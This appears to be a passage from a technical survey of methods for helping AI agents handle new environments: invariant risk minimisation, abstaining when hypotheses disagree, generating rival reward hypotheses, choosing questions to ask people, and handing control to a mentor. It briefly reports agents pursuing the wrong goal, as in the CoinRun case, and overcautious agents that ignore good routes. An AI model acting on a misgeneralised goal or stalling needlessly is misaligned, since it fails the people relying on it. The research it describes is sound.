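Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski soon criticised IRM on theoretical grounds in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020). They analysed a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and others shift between environments. In the linear case, IRM finds the right predictor only if there are more training environments than shifting features. With a hundred shifting features and ten environments, IRM's best solution still uses some of the shifting features. The coloured digits result is consistent with this condition, since two environments were enough for one shifting feature, although the network there wasn't linear.

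For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the shifting features on almost all the training data and uses them everywhere else. It nearly satisfies the practical objective and looks invariant in training. In an environment far enough from those in training, it behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor, and it is wrong almost every time if the shifting features' correlation with the label reverses. The proof shows that the objective barely penalises this predictor, but not that training would find it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, a 2021 paper, found that the practical objective can miss the right invariance even in very simple problems, and can generalise worse than ordinary training.

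Large experiments were also discouraging. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms, including IRM, on seven collections of images, using 45,900 trained networks. Ordinary training, carefully implemented, matched or beat the best methods. One explanation it offers for earlier, more favourable results is how researchers chose settings such as $\lambda$. Researchers who tune these settings on the test environment give their method information it wouldn't have in use, because a designer has no data from deployment.

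By 2025 IRM had a poor reputation but was still widely used. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes it as generalising poorly in both theory and experiments, but includes it because it is popular. Related methods train the network so that its error responds similarly to changes in its weights across environments. *Moment Alignment* (2025) brings several of these methods together, and still names ordinary training as the standard baseline.

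More recent results suggest that how well these methods work depends heavily on the training environments. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports that IRM improved more than ordinary training as environments became more diverse, and that such methods are most fragile when both diversity and data are limited. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (November 2026), Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues tested IRM on three text-classification tasks, each with three kinds of artificial shortcut. The shortcut's strength differed between the two training environments, and the shortcut was reversed in the test. On that test, IRM beat ordinary training in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but it was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate on data like the training data.

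They also tested a naturally occurring shortcut, the association between gender and profession in 397,000 short biographies. Averaged over ten pairs of professions, accuracy when the association was reversed rose from 43 to 79 per cent. For attorneys and paralegals, it rose from 8 to only 47 per cent, about the accuracy of guessing. When the shortcut was an actor's name inserted into film reviews, a strong penalty made the classifier much less sensitive to the name but reduced its overall test accuracy from 73.9 to 70.4 per cent.

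These experiments trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model, the setting where the theory is most favourable, so the results may not hold when training adjusts the whole network. Grunenwald and colleagues also knew which shortcut they wanted to remove and built the environments to vary it, even for the biographies. They cite an earlier study of language inference in which IRM helped little when the environments were naturally occurring genres of text, but helped more when researchers built them around a known bias. Alice could build such environments only for flaws she already suspects, such as those in a sensor she distrusts.

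## Keeping rival interpretations and asking people which is right

Alice can build training environments only for the flaws she suspects, but Rob may be able to find some ambiguities himself. If he keeps several interpretations of his training and they call for different actions, he can hold back or ask Alice which one she meant.

### Acting only when every hypothesis agrees

Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, turned this idea into a rule. The system answers a new input only if every hypothesis that fits all the training data gives the same output, and otherwise replies "don't know". If the system considers the correct hypothesis and the training data contain no errors, every answer is right, because the correct hypothesis fits the data and must agree with the answer. No rule with this guarantee could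 answer more often, since the remaining hypotheses allow at least two outputs for every other input.

For a linear reward, an input passes this test exactly when Rob can build it by adding, subtracting and scaling his training rows. His rows for the two sensors were $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$, so he can act on a cell where both report a target. He can't build $(0, 1)$ from them, so he must ask about the disputed cell. He must also ask about any cell with lava if no training row contained lava.

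Rob doesn't need to list every hypothesis to apply the rule. In the linear case, Khani and colleagues prove that comparing two suitably random members of $\mathcal{C}$ is enough, with probability 1. For example, the weights $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.3, 0.7)$ both give an agreed target a reward of 1, but give the disputed cell rewards of 0.5 and 0.7, respectively.

They tested the method on questions about US geography, which the system had to translate into a formal query language. The system can work out the query for "area of Ohio" from the queries for "cities in Ohio", "cities in Iowa" and "area of Iowa", by taking the first, subtracting the second and adding the third. After 600 training examples, it produced a complete query for 59 per cent of the test questions, and all of those queries were correct. A leading system of the time answered far more questions but got about one answer in eleven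 wrong. The researchers also used the rule to choose which examples to label. When they asked for labels only on questions the system couldn't build from earlier ones, it needed half as many labels to do equally well.

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) had earlier formally defined a learner that may abstain. The learner must either predict the output to within $\epsilon$ or reply "I don't know", after which it observes the output. The probability that it ever makes a worse prediction must be at most $\delta$, and there must be a limit on how often it abstains. Both conditions must hold even if an adversary picks the inputs. This suits a changed environment, where new inputs need not resemble the old ones.

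Their framework was meant for exploration. In one example, an agent has a map showing the features of every road but doesn't know the cost of each feature. It works out what road costs it can from the roads it has travelled. If it can't determine a road's cost, it provisionally assumes the cost is zero and tries that road next. This is a good way to find a short route, but it would send Rob into the lava, so he needs someone to ask.

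In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) proposed using such methods for AI safety. They retell a parable about a neural network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network learned to detect brightness instead, because all the Soviet tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day. They want a system that would recognise that its data contain no Soviet tanks on cloudy days, and would ask only about such cases.

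They also explain why weaker guarantees are not enough. Some methods return a set of possible answers that contains the right one 95 per cent of the time, but even one error may be unacceptable. Much of active learning, in which a system chooses which examples people should label, assumes that future inputs will resemble past ones. That assumption fails if the Soviets start disguising their tanks once they learn about the system.

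### Why larger hypothesis classes cause more abstention

If a designer adds hypotheses to the set that Rob considers, more of them will fit his training data. They are then less likely to all agree, so he abstains at least as often as before, and usually more often.

Suppose all of Rob's training took place in daylight. If he considers only rewards that depend on his sensors' labels, he can act at dusk wherever the sensors agree. If he also considers rewards that depend on the light, he has to ask about every cell at dusk. If he considers every possible function of his inputs, he can act only on inputs identical to those he has already seen. Neural networks can represent so many functions that Rob could do very little if he acted only when every network that fits the data agreed.

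The limit on abstentions also grows with the number of hypotheses. The simplest algorithm of Li and colleagues keeps a finite list of hypotheses and abstains whenever two of them disagree. Each answer it then receives eliminates at least one hypothesis, so with $|\mathcal{H}|$ hypotheses it abstains at most $|\mathcal{H}| - 1$ times. In their example, a fight breaks out in a bar whenever one regular, the instigator, is present, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. Ten regulars make 90 possible instigator-peacemaker pairs, so the owner abstains at most 89 times. An owner who assumed nothing and memorised outcomes might have to see all 1,024 combinations of guests.

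For a linear function of $d$ features, the limit is $d$ abstentions if the observations are exact, but it grows roughly as $d^3/\epsilon^4$ if they are noisy. Other classes can require far more abstentions. For example, suppose the rule has the form "safe only if all of these features are present", with 40 features to choose from. A learner that is allowed to guess makes at most 41 mistakes before it finds the rule, but one that must never be wrong can need about a million abstentions.

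A small class has the opposite danger, because it may not contain the truth. For Rob, the robot that sees only red and green light, exactly one linear reward fits Alice's values for grass and the target, and it assigns lava a value of 1.2. With no other reward to disagree, Rob would drive into the lava without asking. Taylor and colleagues considered this a serious limitation. A variant of the framework still works to some extent when the class lacks the truth, but the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of features, even for linear hypotheses.

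### Producing rival hypotheses with neural networks

Since a designer can't check every network that fits the data, a practical method has to find a few that differ in ways that matter. An ordinary ensemble may not do this, because its members can all learn the same shortcut.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train one network with several output layers, called heads. The heads must all give the right answers on the labelled training data, but the training also pushes them to differ on unlabelled data from the new environment. For heads $f_i$ with predictions $\hat{y}_i$, it minimises

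$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{y}_j)\,\|\,p(\hat{y}_i)\,p(\hat{y}_j)\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

The first term is the error on the labelled data. The second is the mutual information between two heads on the unlabelled data, which measures how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's. The third keeps each head's mix of predictions close to an expected mix $p(y)$, so that no head can differ from the others just by predicting "cow" for every input.

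Rewarding disagreement alone wouldn't work, because a head could always give the opposite of another's answer while relying on the same feature. Suppose two heads each answer "cow" half the time. If they always agree or always disagree, each head's answer determines the other's, and the mutual information is one bit. If one head relies on the animal and the other on the background, and animal and background vary independently in the new pictures, the mutual information is zero.

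A person then labels the few unlabelled inputs on which the heads' predictions differ most, and the method keeps the head that gets most of them right. Labelling a single picture of a cow in the desert can be enough to choose the head.

In one test, every waterbird in the training images was on water and every landbird on land. With two heads and 16 labels, the method classified 82.4 per cent of images correctly in the group where it did worst. An ordinary ensemble classified 34.8 per cent correctly. Letting a person choose between its members raised this only to 36.0 per cent, as choosing helps little if none of the members is right. The method also reached 90.4 per cent accuracy on tumour images from a hospital absent from the labelled data, compared with 86.7 per cent for the next-best method.

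It did worse on photographs of celebrities, with 55 per cent in the worst group. A rival method reached 81 per cent when the researchers could use group labels to choose its settings, but only 41 per cent when they could not.

The method needs unlabelled data in which the features predict different labels. Alice wouldn't have to label any lava, but she would need pictures of it, or recordings in which the sensors disagree. The objective also favours heads that are statistically independent in the new environment. If the animal and the background are still correlated there, the objective penalises the correct pair of heads, and training may produce a less sensible pair.

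### Concept extrapolation in CoinRun

Concept extrapolation means taking the features and concepts an agent learned in training and extending them to new environments. *CoinRun*, the follow-up study that measured how often a coin-collecting agent succeeds by accident, tested a proprietary algorithm for this. The agent trained on the usual levels, with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels without reward, with the coin in random places, and compared what it saw there with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training. The algorithm produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the end.

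The researchers tried two ways of using both candidates. A "prudent" agent maximised their average and got the coin in 65.4 per cent of new levels, compared with 59.1 per cent for the standard agent. For the other agent, a person looked at one typical picture for each candidate and chose the coin candidate. After further training on that candidate, the agent got the coin in 71.7 per cent of levels and turned back for coins that the standard agent ignored.

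The human only had to choose between two pictures, which took very little effort and supplied one bit of information. It matters more that the algorithm can produce the right candidate, and its developers have shown this on only one game. They also don't report how often an agent trained on the true reward in these levels would succeed, so it is unclear whether the remaining failures come from a wrong goal or a lack of skill. Averaging helped partly because an agent can pursue both the coin and the end of the level. It would help less if the two interpretations called for opposite actions.

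### Choosing what to ask

When the hypotheses are rewards with probabilities attached, an agent can choose its questions by how much it expects to learn from the answers. *Active Inverse Reward Design* breaks up Alice's task of writing a reward into a series of small choices. Each question $Q$ offers her a few rewards, and she picks the one that would lead to the best behaviour in the training environment. If $a$ is her answer, $r$ the intended reward and $\mathcal{D}$ the earlier questions and answers, the expected information gain is

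$$\mathcal{H}[a \mid Q, \mathcal{D}] - \mathbb{E}_{r}\,\mathcal{H}[a \mid Q, r]$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy. The first term is high when the agent can't predict her answer. The second removes the part of this uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew what she wanted. If two rewards are equally likely and imply opposite answers, the question is worth one bit. If Alice would be indifferent between the options under both rewards, her answer is just as unpredictable but worth nothing.

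In the paper's example, Alice adjusts the reward of a flight-buying assistant until it picks a $7 nonstop flight. She forgets to penalise overnight flights because the assistant never wrongly picked one. The final reward shows only that she likes the $7 flight best. With the paper's method, she instead chooses between two rewards that she would never have written, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, which shows that she dislikes overnight flights.

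In simulations, asking a series of small questions led to lower regret in new environments than inferring the reward from one complete proxy. However, the answers came from the same model of human error that the method used to interpret them. The method also can't learn the weight of lava if the training environment contains none, because changing that weight wouldn't change what Rob does there.

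*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* addresses this by asking about environments the agent encounters during deployment. The agent collects them in batches, asks the same question about each environment in a batch, and updates its posterior over rewards, which it then uses for the next batch. Until it has learned enough, it plans cautiously, either by assuming the worst case for each state or by subtracting the variance of the possible rewards from their average. Rob would therefore drive around the lava at first and learn about it later.

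In one simulation, each new batch introduced features that had been zero until then. The agent needed about 40 answers to reach optimal behaviour, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start. The reward already included these features, so the experiment didn't test whether an agent can recognise that it needs a new one. With some settings, the agent was so cautious that it stayed near its starting point and ignored good routes, which the paper calls "blindness to success".

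### Asking about poorly taught features

An agent that chooses questions by information gain asks about whatever it is uncertain about, which is a problem if its teaching has left it confident and wrong. Suppose a robot has concluded, with a probability of 95 per cent, that its distance from people doesn't matter. It expects to gain at most 0.29 bits by asking about distance, compared with up to one bit if it thought both answers equally likely, so it will ask about something else first.

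In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) correct the robot's beliefs before it starts to ask questions. They assume that people demonstrating a task attend to some features and neglect others. For example, someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may keep the cup well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to a person. The robot first sorts its features into three groups. It applies a statistical test from the team's earlier work to the demonstrations to find the poorly taught features, and asks a language model about each feature ten times to find the irrelevant ones.

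The robot then summarises what it learned from the demonstrations as a normal distribution over the weights, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and edits this distribution group by group. Precision is the inverse of variance, so a precision of zero means the distribution gives no information about a weight's value.

| Features | New mean | New precision |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | $\mu$, unchanged | $\Sigma^{-1}$ for this group |
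| Poorly taught | 0 | 0 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | $c\,\tilde{\tau}$ for each feature |

Here $c$ is the share of the language model's replies that called the feature irrelevant, and $\tilde{\tau}$ is the median precision of the well-taught features. Almost all the remaining uncertainty concerns the poorly taught features, so when the robot shows the person two trajectories and asks which is better, the usual information-gain rule selects pairs that differ in those features. The robot can also explain what it is unsure about and ask the person to focus on that.

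Merker and colleagues simulated a robot arm in two scenes, one with a stove and one with coffee. Each scene had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones, and the simulated teacher neglected one or two of the relevant ones. They compared the method with standard active learning, which keeps the uncorrected beliefs, by measuring the true reward of the trajectories each ranked highest. Averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the corrected beliefs gave 13.0 per cent more reward after five questions and 11.3 per cent more after ten. The largest gain, 30.8 per cent, came after four questions in the stove scene, when the teacher had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at that person. Shrinking only the irrelevant features helped less, which suggests much of the benefit came from discarding misleading beliefs about the neglected features.

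Twelve people then answered questions about the coffee scene, ten for each of two tasks. They did so under every combination of corrected or uncorrected beliefs, with or without explanations. Correcting the beliefs and giving explanations each significantly increased reward, and together they helped more than their separate effects would predict. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer, lowering reported workload from 25.1 to 17.2 on a scale of 100 when beliefs were corrected. However, participants showed no significant preference for explanations, and one said they "liked balancing" the features themselves.

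The study is small, and it tested the robot's questions more than its ability to diagnose which features were poorly taught. A simulated teacher provided the demonstrations, and the researchers gave the robot the correct grouping of features in every condition. In the simulations, the robot had to work out the grouping itself, and it sometimes classified a well-taught feature as poorly taught. It then discarded good information and did worse until people's answers replaced it. The opposite mistake could be more dangerous, because the robot would remain confident in a poorly taught feature and have little reason to ask about it. Lava would cause trouble even earlier, because the method needs it to be on the list of candidate features.

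### Handing control to a mentor

An agent can also ask which action to take instead of asking for information. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that most learning theory assumes no single mistake does too much harm, so an agent can learn by trying everything. It argues that high-stakes systems should have a designated supervisor they can ask for help, and looks for conditions under which this provably avoids irreparable harm.

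*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proves such a result for an idealised agent. The agent considers many possible environments and maximises its expected reward over them. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could fall as low as $-L$. After a long run of high rewards, it has little to gain from a new scheme and much to lose. If its best plan has an expected value of −1 or less, it hands control to a mentor, who may be a person or a trusted program.

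For example, let $L = 99$, and suppose a plan leads to the lowest reward forever with probability $p$ and otherwise always earns 1. Its value is $(1-p) - 99p = 1 - 100p$, which reaches −1 when $p$ is 2 per cent. The agent therefore calls the mentor unless it has a plan with a risk below 2 per cent. With a larger $L$, it calls at a lower risk.

The agent also hands control to a mentor at random, so that it can learn from what the mentor does. At step $t$ it does so with probability $t^{-1/3}$, for $\ln t / (6(1-\gamma))$ steps, where $\gamma$ sets how much it values later rewards. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent then does about as well as its best mentor on all but a share of steps that shrinks to zero. They also prove that its own plans will never be the first to cause an event that a short enough computable rule can describe. If no mentor ever drives into lava, and a short enough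 rule can describe "driving into lava", then the agent won't either.

These guarantees hold only if the true environment is among those the agent considers and the mentors are safe, and no computer could run the agent exactly. The safety guarantee covers only the first occurrence of each kind of event, so one bad example from a mentor removes the protection. The need for a mentor also fades slowly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the schedule in the proof leaves a mentor in control about 70 per cent of the time around the millionth step and about a quarter of the time around the billionth.

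Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studies agents that have no mentor to ask, because capable mentors can be expensive or impractical at scale. The agent can always abstain for a reward of 0, or it can act, which earns at most 1 but may lose an unlimited amount. Plaut's algorithm explores only where it can guarantee that an error won't be catastrophic, which in practice means on inputs not too far from its training. If every input is far from training, the agent can't explore safely, and Plaut proves that it can't bring its average regret down to zero. Rob would therefore need help to do well on a map of entirely unfamiliar terrain.

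### Delay, cost and missing questions

Whether a question is worth asking depends on what the agent would do without an answer. In the earlier map, the short route crosses lava, and the lava weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. Crossing is worth −5 on average and the detour −8. If Rob asks first, he takes the detour when lava is harmful and crosses otherwise, for an average of (−8 − 5 + 5)/3, or about −2.7. An answer is therefore worth about 2.3 points if Rob would otherwise have crossed, and 5.3 if he would have cautiously taken the detour. Asking is worthwhile if this gain outweighs Alice's time and the delay. Asking complements caution because good answers recover much of what caution gives up.

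Delay is a harder constraint on the road. A car at 45 km/h covers 125 metres in the ten seconds a remote operator might need to reply, so it needs something safe to do in the meantime. New conditions also tend to affect many agents at once, as when requests from Waymo's cars piled up during the San Francisco power cut. Asking people before deployment avoids the wait, but only for situations already recorded or simulated.

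People's answers can also be wrong. If the pictures that Rob shows Alice don't reveal that a patch is lava, she may approve the route across it, and he will become more confident in a mistake. Choosing questions only for their ambiguity can make this worse. *Reliable prediction* warns that active learning may ask people "weird" questions instead of informative ones, and suggests drawing questions from a realistic model of what people would be asked. Explanations help people notice the relevant feature, but the version of Merker and colleagues' method that uses them assumes that the person considers only the feature named. If she also considers other features, the robot will wrongly attribute her whole answer to the named one.

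The most serious objection is that an agent may not know it should ask. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) cites research in which even the best language models misjudged their own competence in more than one case in five. Keeping rival hypotheses is meant to replace such self-assessment with an objective test, but the test covers only the hypotheses the agent keeps and the inputs they receive. If the classifier in the hardest version of Lavaland labels a patch of lava as dirt, every reward hypothesis that depends only on the labels treats the patch as dirt, so these hypotheses all agree and Rob drives on. Rob can ask about the lava only if at least one of his hypotheses uses the raw readings.
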